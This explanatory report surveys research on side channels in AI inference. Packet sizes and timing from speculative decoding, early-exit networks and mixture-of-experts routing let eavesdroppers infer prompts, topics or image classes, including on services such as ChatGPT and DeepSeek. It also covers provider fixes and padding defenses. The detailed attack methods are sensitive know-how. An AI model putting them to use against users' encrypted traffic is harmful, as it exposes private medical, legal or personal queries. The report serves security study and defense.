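The test under load is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The attacker profiled a quiet server and then attacked a simulated busy one, but a real attacker could record new examples at busy times. At every temperature, accuracy from packet sizes was identical with and without load, as expected if the simulation changed only the times. Real load can also change the sizes. DSpark, for example, checks fewer draft tokens when traffic is heavy.

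### Image classifiers over 700 miles

The attack on image classifiers held up better over distance. Akinsanya and Brennan put some of their adaptive networks on a Google server in South Carolina and timed the replies from New Jersey, about 700 miles away. A round trip took 13.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The table compares accuracy in each network's most revealing cluster of times with the earlier results from the local network:

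| Images | Network | Local network | Internet | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | RANet | 95.1% | 86.5% | 50% |
| Moles | MSDNet | 89.3% | 83.0% | 50% |
| Moles | Branchy-AlexNet | 82.6% | 84.9% | 50% |
| Faces | SDN | 94.3% | 92.9% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BlockDrop | 98.9% | 76.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | SkipNet | 61.0% | 60.0% | 10% |

RANet's best cluster still contained almost a quarter of the mole images, so the leak remained serious. Accuracy over all images fell the most for BlockDrop, from 25.9% to 17.1%. Branchy-AlexNet's slight improvement suggests that changes of two or three points mean little.

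These results probably overstate what an attacker could learn from one photograph. Akinsanya and Brennan timed each profiling image ten times, averaged the results and removed outliers. Averaging ten timings reduces noise of 1.1 milliseconds to about 0.35. By the formula, two exits must be at least 3.6 milliseconds apart for a 5% error rate with a single timing, but only 1.1 milliseconds apart after averaging.

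The server handled each image separately, as in the local tests. If a server processed images in batches and returned the results together, an easy image might have to wait for a hard one. *Mirage* (2026), a paper about cache timing, says that testing one request at a time favors the attacker, since production servers use batches.

### When timing is enough

Timing alone works best when the difference in response times is large compared with the server's normal timing variation, as it may be with long hidden reasoning or two very different topics. For an image classifier that returns one short label, time may be the only useful signal because the reply size hardly varies.

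To identify one question among 50, an attacker needs the detailed speculation pattern, which packet timing reveals only if the server sends each token in its own packet. If the server sends one packet per cycle, as an unmodified vLLM server does, nearly all the information is in the packet sizes, and an attacker with only the arrival times would learn little beyond the number of cycles.

An eavesdropper who records packets sees both their timing and their sizes, and can use both. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* so classifies the speculative decoding leak as traffic analysis in which timing may play a part, rather than as a pure timing channel. A noisy network therefore gives users little protection unless the service also hides packet sizes.

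## Have these attacks worked on commercial services?

Yes, some worked in 2024 and 2025. Researchers could tell two known prompts apart almost perfectly on GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, and often identified the topic of a ChatGPT conversation from encrypted traffic. Most of these attacks used packet sizes as well as timing, and several providers have since disguised their packet sizes. The companies have also released newer models, and no published attack appears to have been demonstrated on the services people use in late 2026.

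### GPT-4 becomes faster on easy prompts

Carlini and Nasr first checked whether GPT-4's speed depended on the prompt. They sent it easy requests, such as "count from 1 to 100", and harder ones, such as writing a program to check whether a number is prime. They timed the first 100 tokens of each answer.

| Release | Speed on easy prompts compared with hard ones |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | The same |
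| GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024 | 10% faster |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Twice as fast |

Speculative decoding could easily produce a twofold difference, as the earlier worked example showed. But Carlini and Nasr did not try to identify OpenAI's method, and any other method that does less work on easy text could look the same from outside.

### Two prompts on GPT-3.5 and Claude 3

Carlini and Nasr then repeated their simplest test, which compared 50 random numbers with the first 50 numbers in order, through the companies' APIs, which let other programs call a model. After profiling each prompt with 250 queries, they could tell with 94.7% accuracy which one a user had sent to GPT-3.5. An attacker who accepted only the clearest matches could catch half of the target requests without a false alarm. GPT-3.5 was the least vulnerable OpenAI model they tested.

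The delays on GPT-3.5 don't look like ordinary speculative decoding, because they were similar for both prompts until about the 50th token. After that, the ordered numbers arrived in a pattern of one delayed token followed by two very fast ones, while the random numbers continued as before. A drafter that ran throughout the answer should have sped up the ordered numbers much earlier, since they are easier to predict. Carlini and Nasr suspect the server switched to a different way of generating text partway through.

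The same attack was at first only 60% accurate on Claude 3 Opus. Traces were hard to compare because the server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the tenth packet might contain the tenth token in one answer and the fourteenth in another.

Carlini and Nasr solved the problem by using each packet's size to estimate how many tokens it contained. Anthropic's server wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting, so packets with one, two or three tokens fell into clearly separate size ranges. They then lined up the delays by token instead of by packet, which raised accuracy to 100%. Merging tokens therefore doesn't hide timing if the attacker can still count them, but this attack used packet sizes as well as timing.

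### Larger models, newer releases and old profiles

Larger models leaked more for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The attack worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and its success rose from Claude 3 Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. It also rose with each of the three GPT-4 releases. Carlini and Nasr attribute both trends to efficient inference, since it benefits larger models more and newer models had presumably been optimized more. This is plausible, but the models also differed in other ways, and three releases of one model are weak evidence of a trend.

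An attacker's recorded examples can go out of date. Carlini and Nasr profiled four models on one day and repeated the attack over the following month:

- On Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, it stayed as effective as on the first day.
- On GPT-4 Turbo, it slowly became less effective.
- On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it remained effective for about a month and then suddenly fell to chance.

The sudden fall suggests that OpenAI changed how it served GPT-3.5. The slow decline on GPT-4 Turbo could come from frequent small changes to the servers or from changes in the number of users. Neither drop would stop an attacker for long, because profiling two prompts again takes only 500 queries. Keeping profiles of thousands of prompts up to date would take many more queries.

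### The ChatGPT website

Websites add their own software between the model and the user, which could disturb the timing. Carlini and Nasr therefore used an automated browser to test chatgpt.com with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For the topic test, they asked 40 questions about medicine or programming, 20 times each. For the language test, they requested three-paragraph stories in ten languages, 300 times each.

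The classifier that had worked on the API scored below 30%, so they trained a small neural network on both the delays and the packet sizes. They used only the first 400 packets of each answer and discarded answers with fewer, so the network couldn't rely on total length.

| What the attacker guesses | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (two possibilities) | 79% | 82% | 50% |
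| Language (ten possibilities) | 49% | 48% | 10% |

The language result is the stronger of the two compared with guessing. German, Russian and Chinese were especially easy to recognize. Identifying the language doesn't require speculative decoding, because languages differ in how many characters and bytes each token contains, and packet sizes were visible on the network.

The topic result comes from a single reply, and accuracy might have increased over a conversation, as it did on the open models. But the test used only 40 questions. If repeats of the same question appeared in both the training and test data, the network could have recognized particular answers instead of the topic.

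### Medical and financial applications

In *Wiretapping LLMs*, Soleimani and colleagues tried their attack on ChatGPT as well as vLLM. They define security through indistinguishability, much as in the distinguishing game, and use the attack to show that real services with streaming APIs fail this standard.

The attack combines token sizes with signs of server-side speedups. According to Zhang and colleagues, it used only the first 24 token lengths.

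The attack was 50% to 90% accurate on ChatGPT, compared with 71% to 92% on vLLM. Whether 50% is better than guessing depends on how many values the attribute could take. At least one attribute leaked badly, with 90% accuracy, though much of that accuracy may have come from token sizes.

### Times against sizes on 28 models

*Whisper Leak* measures the two signals separately. McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could tell questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated ones. They sent each of 28 commercial models 100 versions of the target question, repeating each version 100 times, along with up to 11,716 other questions. They held out a fifth of the target versions for testing, so the classifier had to recognize new wordings.

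They score the attack by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across every level of recall. A perfect attack scores 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. The table gives the best score among the three types of classifier for seven of the services.

| Service | Times alone | Sizes alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 64.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, hosted by DeepSeek | 65.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
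| GPT-4.1 nano, hosted by OpenAI | 77.8% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, hosted by Microsoft | 85.4% | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 57.6% | 74.9% | 77.5% |

Sizes were usually much more informative than times. With one of the classifiers, an LSTM, the median score across the 28 models was about 97% using sizes and 71% using times. Times gave higher scores for only four models, three of them versions of Gemini. For those three, Google's servers sent an average of about 18 to 56 tokens at once, which would make the lengths of individual words harder to infer.

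Adding times to sizes rarely helped where sizes alone already gave a nearly perfect score, but for Claude 3 Haiku it raised the score from 80% with either signal alone to 91%.

### Why speculative decoding may not be the cause

Classification using packet times alone did better than guessing on all 28 models, but that doesn't show that speculative decoding caused the leak. McDonald and Bar Or say that many factors besides efficient inference may affect timing. One is answer length. Their LSTM received the full sequence of delays for most answers, which also revealed roughly how many packets each answer contained. Answers about money laundering may tend to be longer or shorter than answers to random questions.

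The way a company serves a model also matters. GPT-4.1 nano leaked more through timing when Microsoft hosted it and more through sizes when OpenAI did. The two companies may have used different speedups, grouped tokens differently or handled different loads. Pouryousef and colleagues' own timing plot for open models has the same problem. It shows differences between categories of prompt, but it can't separate the time spent generating tokens from the effects of serving and packing them.

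To isolate the effect of speculative decoding, a researcher would have to send the same prompts to the same model on the same servers with speculation on and off, which an outsider can't do on a commercial service. The closest substitute is to compare successive GPT-4 releases. The leak grew across those releases as the difference in speed between easy and hard prompts grew, but OpenAI also changed the model between them.

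### Counting tokens on DeepSeek

The best evidence of a speculation pattern on a commercial service comes from DeepSeek, because it is publicly known to use multi-token prediction. Zhang and colleagues collected about 10,000 DeepSeek traces and about 5,000 from OpenAI's models, using the same ten medical and ten legal topics as in their vLLM tests.

DeepSeek's website sent each token in its own packet, so tokens from the same group arrived in a quick burst. Its API sent each group in one packet. An eavesdropper could still count the tokens in a packet, because each token added about 264 bytes of formatting. For example, an 804-byte packet contained three tokens with a total of 12 characters (804 − 3 × 264 = 12).

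The table shows how often the classifier found the correct topic, which guessing would do about 10% of the time.

| Service | Counts alone, medical | Counts alone, legal | With token lengths, medical | With token lengths, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek website | 73.3% | 54.5% | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | 72.6% | 53.8% | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 10.1% | 73.0% | 80.7% |

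Token counts revealed a lot on DeepSeek but nothing measurable on GPT-4o. About 98% of the GPT-4o packets contained exactly two tokens, so the counts hardly varied. Zhang and colleagues note that this result conflicts with *Wiretapping LLMs*. They suggest that OpenAI either used more low-level optimizations or deliberately rearranged its packets. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because *Wiretapping LLMs* also used token sizes, which still worked on GPT-4o.

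Even on DeepSeek, the token counts may reflect more than speculative decoding. The packets that marked new lines and sections held three tokens, more than DeepSeek's one-token drafter could yield in a cycle, so the server may have grouped some tokens for other reasons.

DeepSeek has since switched to DSpark, which changes how many tokens each cycle can produce. Nobody appears to have repeated the attack on the new system.

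### Disclosures and fixes

Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about their attack in January 2024 and Anthropic in April. In March, providers were also responding to the token-length attack by Weiss and colleagues. Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies, added a field of random length to each streamed message. Carlini and Nasr report that their own attack still worked after services fixed the token-length leak.

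McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. All their measurements predate the fixes that followed:

| Provider | Date of fix | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Random text of varying length in a field called "obfuscation" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not described |
| Mistral | September 2025 | A field called "p" with a similar effect |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | The same kind of field as OpenAI's, on models hosted by Azure |

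Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied. Microsoft tested Azure's fix and concluded that the attack no longer posed a practical risk there.

These fixes mainly target message sizes. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of documentation for its Java software, describes the random text as a way to even out those sizes. The text is included by default, but developers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. It doesn't affect the timing of messages.

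The 2025 fix also casts doubt on the GPT-4o results in the table above. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenAI's API as unpadded, which may have been true when they collected their data. But they calculated token lengths from the unencrypted replies, which would give the same lengths with or without padding. OpenAI's random text would make an eavesdropper's estimates of those lengths much less reliable.

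Zhang and colleagues report that by late 2025 the official chat websites for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini grouped tokens and padded them into packets of several thousand bytes. Of the seven arrangements they surveyed, they considered only this one fully protected, and they did not attack it. Carlini and Nasr's attack on the ChatGPT website would therefore probably work less well now.

A chatbot built on a protected API doesn't automatically protect its own users. OpenAI's padding covers only the connection between OpenAI and the chatbot company's server. If that server forwards the answer one token at a time, an eavesdropper near the user can see the token lengths again. Zhang and colleagues built such a chatbot with GPT and Next.js, a popular web framework, and identified 92.0% of the medical topics and 89.2% of the legal ones. Token counts alone were again almost useless, so the leak came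 from token lengths.

Research from 2026 doesn't settle how much current services leak. The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, published in September, is about cloud services, but its 60,000 conversations come from open models run on the researchers' own server.

### Evidence of misuse

No attack of this kind outside research is publicly documented. In *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, iTnews reported no indication that anyone had exploited Whisper Leak outside research. Cloudflare said in 2024 that it had seen no malicious use of the token-length leak, only the researchers' own tests.

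That is weak evidence that nobody has tried. An eavesdropper on a wireless network or at an internet provider only copies packets, which neither the user nor the AI company can detect. The company could see the attacker's profiling requests, but a few hundred ordinary questions from a paying customer would not look suspicious.

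## Which speedups leak most?

Speculative decoding probably leaks more than any other speedup to someone watching the network, because one streamed answer produces a long pattern, while an early exit produces a single delay. Of the drafters tested, a retrieval drafter leaked most. Mixture-of-experts models leak a lot to a program on the same machine, but probably very little through response times.

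### Why the headline scores don't give a ranking

The accuracy figures for the attacks on REST and BlockDrop measure different things. The attack on REST used packet sizes to pick one of 50 known questions, and it was right 100% of the time. The best result for BlockDrop was 98.9% for naming one of ten kinds of object from a delay, and it covers only the 5% of pictures in one cluster.

Comparing speedups within a study is safer than comparing them across studies, but differences between models can still skew the results. Carlini and Nasr found some of their five speedups far more vulnerable than others, but warn against ranking them because the underlying models differed. Wei and colleagues also ran each drafting method with a different target model.

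The choice of classifier can affect the attack's accuracy more than the choice of speedup. On EAGLE at low temperature, the random forest was 77.6% accurate and a Gaussian mixture model 27.2%, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst speedups in the same study. The ranking of speedups also depends on what the attacker can see. On the mixed set of questions, LADE leaked more than BiLD when packet sizes included word lengths, but padding every token to the same length reversed the order.

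A fair test would send the same questions to the same target model, using a different speedup each time. Jones and colleagues did this with seven drafters, but they measured speed, not leakage.

### Four factors

Four things determine how much a speedup can leak:

- The number of timings an observer can tell apart. A network with three exits has at most three, while a streamed answer adds another measurement with every cycle.
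- The size of the gaps compared with the noise. Neighboring exits may be a millisecond apart. A rejected draft can cost tens of milliseconds, and hidden reasoning can take minutes.
- How closely the timing follows the private property. Exits that separate large objects from small ones reveal little about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog.
- Whether the same request produces the same timing again. A fixed image classifier sends the same picture to the same exit every time, but a chatbot may word its answer differently.

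Early exit and speculative decoding have opposite strengths here. Exits are highly repeatable but few, whereas speculation patterns are long but vary between runs.

Information theory combines three of these factors in one formula. If S is the secret and T the timing, the information that T reveals about S is

I(S; T) = H(T) − H(T | S).

H(T) measures how unpredictable the timing T is when the secret S is unknown, and H(T | S) measures how unpredictable it remains once S is known. Both are in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Noise limits how many different values of T the observer can distinguish.

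With three exits, H(T) is at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits per query. Sending the same picture again leaks nothing more, because it takes the same exit. Actual leaks are much smaller than this. Based on Akinsanya and Brennan's cluster results, RANet's timing leaks roughly 0.22 of the one bit needed to know for certain whether a mole is benign.

For speculative decoding with four-token drafts and an acceptance rate of 0.7, the formula gives about 2.2 bits of unpredictability per cycle, or 220 bits over 100 cycles. This assumes that every token has the same independent chance of acceptance. An observer could use all 220 bits to identify a question if the whole pattern repeated each time someone asked it, but none of them if the pattern were random noise. Even if only 5% of the information repeated, those 11 bits would in principle be enough to pick one question out of 2,000.

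Raising the limit further may add little because it is already so high. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the draft length, the accuracy of identifying topics from token counts rose by only one to four percentage points.

### What temperature does to a speculation pattern

Temperature changes how repeatable a pattern is. The table shows how often Wei and colleagues identified the right question out of 50 as they raised it:

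| Speedup | Target model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | Llama 2, 7 billion | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | Llama 3, 8 billion | 77.6% | 24.0% |

BiLD scored 95.2% on the questions that all begin the same way. On the mixed set at a temperature of 0.8, it scored 52%, compared with 68% for LADE and 45% for EAGLE.

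A higher temperature disturbs the pattern in two ways. First, the model picks unusual words more often, and the rest of the answer may then differ. If each token has a 0.5% chance of departing from the usual text, a 200-token answer comes out unchanged 37% of the time. If the chance is 2%, that falls to less than 2%. Second, sampling makes the check on drafted tokens partly random, so the same text can produce different token counts on different runs.

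Drafts tend to be rejected more often at higher temperatures. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) cites early tests on Google's T5-XXL model in which acceptance rates were higher at temperature 0 than at temperature 1.

Wei and colleagues attribute REST's more frequent correct guesses and more stable pattern to its stored collection of conversations. REST looks up the most recent words of the answer, so a stock phrase can trigger the same burst wherever it appears. A small drafting model uses more of the preceding text, so a change in earlier wording may alter its later guesses.

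The drafter may not be the only reason. Vicuna's answers might vary less than the other models' answers at the same temperature, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. REST and BiLD at least used target models of the same size, so comparing them is more informative than REST's lead over LADE.

EAGLE's lower score fits its narrower range of token counts, typically two to four per cycle. But EAGLE was also the only method tested over a long-distance connection, where combining packets that arrived close together may have merged neighboring cycles and hidden part of the pattern.

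On reworded questions, the attacker's classifier became moderately more accurate as temperature rose, because more varied training examples made it less likely to memorize the details of one answer.

### Exit thresholds

In early-exit networks and cascades, the operator's confidence threshold affects which inputs exit early and how much an early exit reveals about them. With a strict threshold, only the clearest inputs exit early, and nearly all of them may belong to one category, whereas a relaxed threshold lets a more mixed group exit.

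Akinsanya and Brennan tested three settings. For the two cascades on mole images, the results were:

| Network | Thresholds | Accuracy in best cluster | Share of images in that cluster | Average leak per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANet | Strict | 100% | 0.5% | 0.12 bits |
| RANet | Balanced | 95.1% | 23.4% | 0.22 bits |
| RANet | Relaxed | 75.0% | 1.4% | 0.08 bits |
| MSDNet | Strict | 100% | 3.7% | 0.18 bits |
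| MSDNet | Balanced | 89.3% | 20.8% | 0.14 bits |
| MSDNet | Relaxed | 67.0% | 49.3% | 0.06 bits |

The last column is an estimate calculated from their figures for all the clusters, not just the best one:

average leak = 1 − Σ wⱼ H(aⱼ),

where wⱼ is the share of images in cluster j, aⱼ is the attack's accuracy there, and H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). This treats the attack's accuracy in a cluster as the share of moles there that belong to the more common category.

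RANet leaks most under strict thresholds when judged by its best cluster. But that cluster holds only about 12 of the 2,400 images, and RANet's average leak under strict thresholds is roughly half its average under balanced ones. MSDNet's average leak is slightly higher under strict thresholds, so stricter thresholds are not always safer. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people, because anyone whose picture falls in a perfectly pure cluster has no protection.

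The relaxed setting leaked the least on average for both networks. It was also 20% to 23% faster than the balanced setting, but about three percentage points less accurate.

On face images, Branchy-AlexNet followed the same pattern as the cascades. When the threshold became stricter, accuracy in its best cluster rose from 78.3% to 100%, and the cluster shrank from 4.2% of the faces to 0.7%. SDN was an exception, because accuracy in its best cluster fell from 94.3% to 90.9% as the cluster shrank from 5.4% of the faces to 1.5%.

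### Deeper networks

Layer-skipping networks have no such threshold, but their depth matters. In Akinsanya and Brennan's tests on CIFAR-10, the attack's overall accuracy was 25.9% against a BlockDrop network with 54 blocks, but only 10.7% against a version with 15 blocks. Guessing would score 10%. In one cluster of pictures for each network, the attack was much more accurate, at 98.9% for the deeper network and 87.5% for the shallower one. The 87.5% figure overstates how much the shallower network leaked, because it applies to just 0.27% of the pictures, about 27 out of 10,000, and the timing was almost useless for nearly all the rest.

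The same effect was weaker in SkipNet. Increasing the number of blocks from 18 to 54 raised accuracy from 39.6% to 61.0% in its best cluster and from 15.8% to 17.6% overall.

Akinsanya and Brennan suggest that deeper networks leak more because they have more possible routes. The deep BlockDrop network used 469 combinations of blocks and the shallow one used 53. But an observer can't distinguish all of these, because two routes with the same number of blocks may take about the same time. In both networks, the times formed only two clusters. Extra depth may also help the attacker by widening the gap between the fastest and slowest pictures. The evidence for a general effect of depth is weak because it comes from only two pairs of networks.

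### Mixture-of-experts routing

At each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses a few experts for each token (6 of 64 in DeepSeek-V2 Lite). These choices depend heavily on the text. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) recovers tokens from them, but assumes the attacker already has a record of the choices.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how many tokens each of DeepSeek-V2 Lite's 1,664 experts processed for prompts about different illnesses. The counts differed significantly for 353 experts between the common cold and hemophilia, and for 85 between liver and colon cancer. By monitoring processor caches and a graphics processor's activity, they inferred private details in health records with 99.8% success and recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the model's responses. The attacker needed a program on the same machine. They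 say that software-based methods such as timing crafted prompts cannot easily capture these patterns.

One reason is that the experts in a layer are normally the same size and each token uses the same number of them. The model therefore does about the same amount of work whichever experts it picks. When several users share a batch, their choices can still affect the time, because the processor has to load every expert that anyone in the batch needs. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) models the time for one layer as

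time = b × T + a × B × k,

where T is the number of different experts in use, B is the number of tokens in the batch, k is the number of experts per token, and a and b are constants. Only T depends on what the users wrote. If tokens chose their experts at random from a total of N, its average would be

T = N × (1 − (1 − k/N)ᴮ).

In a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, where each token uses eight, 16 tokens use about 82 experts and 64 tokens use about 126. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, so one person's text hardly changes the number in use.

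Measurements support the model. *BASE* (2026) found that the time per token grew about linearly with the number of active experts, and *Efficient MoE Serving in the Memory-Bound Regime* (2025) reports that this number determines a layer's running time. In *RankCast* (2026), each additional active expert added 9.5 microseconds per layer on Qwen3-235B and 6.2 microseconds on the newer Qwen3.5-397B.

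If someone's text activates one extra expert at each of 90 layers, and each adds 9.5 microseconds, a pass takes about 0.9 milliseconds longer. That is similar to the jitter on a good internet connection, but over 200 passes the difference would grow to 0.17 seconds, enough to stand out. However, other users' tokens also change the number of active experts, so the observer can't tell whose text caused the delay.

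The wait for the first token is a more plausible remote signal. Large services spread a model's experts over several processors, and when the service processes a long prompt, the busiest processor delays the rest. *PROBE* (2026) reports that a prompt's content can send a disproportionate share of its tokens to particular experts, which lengthens this wait. A prompt that concentrates on a few experts might therefore take longer than a varied one of equal length. Nobody appears to have tested whether an eavesdropper could use this difference, and queueing delays would obscure it.

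Designs that do more computation for some tokens than for others would leak more. Kalyanapu and colleagues note that such designs have been proposed, with experts of different sizes or a varying number of experts per token. Their own attack, which ran on the same processor core as the model, relied on a difference in computation between two experts. When that difference narrowed from eight layers to four, the attack's accuracy fell from 100% to 82%.

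### The order depends on the observer

A speedup that reveals little over the network may reveal nearly all of a prompt and its answer to the host. Some systems skip neurons that are inactive for the current token to avoid reading their weights from memory. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked such a system inside a protected virtual machine. The host couldn't read the machine's contents, but it could see which pages of memory the model used. By monitoring only 100 neurons in the first layer, they reconstructed prompts and answers with a score above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap on which a perfect match scores 1. The attack didn't use response times, and an eavesdropper on the network couldn't carry it out.

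The table therefore lists the observer with each leak:

| Speedup or variable work | Observable | Private content shown to leak | Observer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval drafting | Packet sizes | Known questions | Network | One laboratory study |
| Retrieval drafting | Tokens per cycle | Phrases in the drafter's collection | User | One laboratory study |
| Other speculative decoding | Packet sizes and times | Known questions, topics | Network | Several studies, including a live service |
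| Early exit and cascades | Delay per request | Mole type, age group | Network | One study, local and remote |
| Layer skipping in image classifiers | Delay per request | Object type, for a few pictures | Network | One study, local and remote |
| Layer skipping in language models | Time per token | None | Network | Inferred from design |
| Variable answer length | Total time | Language, classifier's decision | Network | One study, several models |
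| Variable hidden reasoning | Pause before the answer | None | Network | Inferred |
| Mixture of experts | Caches, processor activity | Health details, answers | Program on the same machine | Laboratory attacks, none remote |
| Skipping inactive neurons | Memory pages used | Nearly whole prompts and answers | Host | One laboratory study |

"None" means nobody appears to have demonstrated a leak, which is weak evidence of safety. Hidden reasoning, for example, has by far the largest timing gaps in the table. If its length closely tracks a private property in some application, it could leak more about a single request than an early exit does.

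## How well do padding, aggregation and constant-rate sending work?

Sending equal-sized packets at fixed intervals should hide everything about a streamed answer except its total length. Random padding and aggregation add less overhead but hide less. In laboratory tests, they brought the accuracy of some attacks close to that of random guessing, but attackers could still identify between a quarter and a half of the questions when the model used REST, which drafts tokens by retrieval. These defenses change only how the server sends the answer, so the model runs as fast as before.

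### Fixed padding

With fixed padding, the server pads every packet to the same size, which must be large enough for the longest possible burst of tokens. Wei and colleagues padded the text in each packet to 1,024 bytes, because some recent systems can produce up to 128 tokens in one cycle. Their attack on the 50 medical questions was then 2% to 4% accurate, compared with 2% for guessing.

The padding multiplied the amount of text by 230. This figure overstates the increase in total traffic because it ignores formatting, and the average packet held only about 4.5 bytes of text. If a packet also carried 264 bytes of formatting, as a one-token packet did on DeepSeek's API, padding would make it about five times as large. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer that takes 72 cycles, the padded text would total 74 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph.

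Padding has to cover the formatting too, because its size can reveal how many tokens a packet contains, as it did on DeepSeek.

Even when all packets are the same size, an observer can see how many cycles an answer took and when each cycle ended. The classifier in these tests apparently did not use the number of packets. In six of the nine tests of fixed padding, it scored exactly 2%, the score it would get by guessing the same question every time. An attacker who counted packets should do better, because answers to different questions normally take different numbers of cycles.

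### Random padding

A cheaper method is to add a random number of bytes to each packet. Wei and colleagues tested several maximum amounts:

| Maximum padding | LADE | REST | BiLD | Increase in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% | None |
| 6 bytes | 25.6% | 90.4% | 26.8% | 1.5–1.9× |
| 12 bytes | 13.6% | 75.6% | 11.6% | 2.0–2.8× |
| 24 bytes | 8.4% | 48.0% | 5.2% | 3.1–4.6× |
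| 48 bytes | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% | 5.1–8.2× |

Even with the most padding, the attack on REST was right 34.4% of the time on the questions that all begin the same way. REST's speculation patterns vary less between runs than those of the other drafters, so the noise hides less of the signal.

An attacker can average out random noise. Padding of 0 to 48 bytes has a standard deviation of about 14 bytes. If the packets of two known answers typically differ by 5 bytes, an attacker who sees one packet would pick the right answer only about 55% of the time. Averaging over 100 packets raises this to about 96% if the answers repeat exactly, because the random errors partly cancel while the real differences add up. The attacker can also remove the noise from the example traces by recording each question many times. Fixed padding makes every packet the same size, so there is no noise to average out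 and no size difference to find.

Random padding also can't make a packet smaller. If the maximum padding is 48 bytes, a packet with 60 bytes of text and padding combined must contain at least 12 bytes of text, which rules out a single short word.

Several companies nevertheless chose random padding, probably because it is easy to add. In Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, each example message contains a short piece of the answer and a field called "p" of 2 to 37 meaningless characters. Customers did not have to change their software. OpenAI describes the overhead of its own random text as small.

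McDonald and Bar Or tested such padding on Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini by recording traffic with and without it in parallel. The attack's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 97.5% to 92.9% with padding. They concluded that the remaining leak is probably not a practical risk with current techniques.

A fall of less than five points near the top of this scale can matter a great deal when the target is rare. The main experiment, on unprotected services, includes projections for one target conversation among ten thousand others. For all 17 models that scored at least 97%, the attacker could catch a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm. For the other 11, which scored 93.4% or lower, at most 1.5% of the alarms would be correct if the attacker caught the same share.

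However, McDonald and Bar Or did not publish such a projection for the padded traffic. Scores also varied between data collections. The same type of classifier scored 91.3% on this model in the main experiment, without padding. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one model and one type of classifier.

### Fake packets

Packet injection mixes fake packets with the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or prefer it to constant-rate sending because it never delays real tokens. In their simulation, fake packets came about twice as often as real ones normally did, and had similar sizes. Traffic typically grew to two or three times its original volume. When the attack had both packet sizes and times, its score on GPT-4o mini fell from 98.1% to 93.3%.

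The benefit varied widely between models. With packet sizes alone, the score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 Mini but rose from 81.0% to 81.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With times alone, it did not fall by more than eight points on any of the eight models tested.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a simpler version, which inserts copies of real packets at random positions in the stream. Adding a small share of copies barely affected topic recognition. Accuracy usually fell sharply only when there was at least one copy for every two real packets.

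Like random padding, packet injection obscures the signal with noise but doesn't remove it. Real packets still leave at their original times, so easy text may produce more packets per second than hard text.

### Sending several cycles together

Aggregation gives the attacker one total in place of many separate measurements. Wei and colleagues combined the output of up to 20 cycles in each packet. The lowest accuracies they found were:

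| Questions | LADE | REST | BiLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known wording, no aggregation | 65% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Known wording, with aggregation | 9.2% | 52% | 11.2% |
| Reworded, no aggregation | 14% | 40% | 20% |
| Reworded, with aggregation | 5.2% | 17.6% | 4% |

This protection makes updates less frequent. If a cycle takes 36 milliseconds, a packet leaves every 0.72 seconds and contains about 55 tokens at an acceptance rate of 0.7. The application could display the words gradually so that the text doesn't jump, but the first words would still arrive later.

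A 200-token answer would then fit in four packets. Their sizes can still be enough to identify which of 50 known answers was sent, since each size reflects the length of a whole passage.

The leak also depends on the rule for releasing packets. If the server sends a packet every 20 cycles, packets leave at fairly steady times but vary in size. Waiting for 20 tokens instead moves part of the leak from size to timing, because the sizes then vary only with the lengths of the words, but the waits vary with the acceptance rate. In the earlier example, 20 tokens take about 180 milliseconds at an acceptance rate of 0.9 and 370 milliseconds at 0.5.

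Some commercial services already group tokens, probably to reduce the number of messages and not for security. McDonald and Bar Or trained their classifiers on this grouped traffic, so their results show what an attacker can do after adapting to aggregation. The last column shows the projected share of correct alarms when the attacker catches 20% of the targets and one conversation in about ten thousand is a target:

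| Model | Tokens per message | Attack score | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 1.2% |
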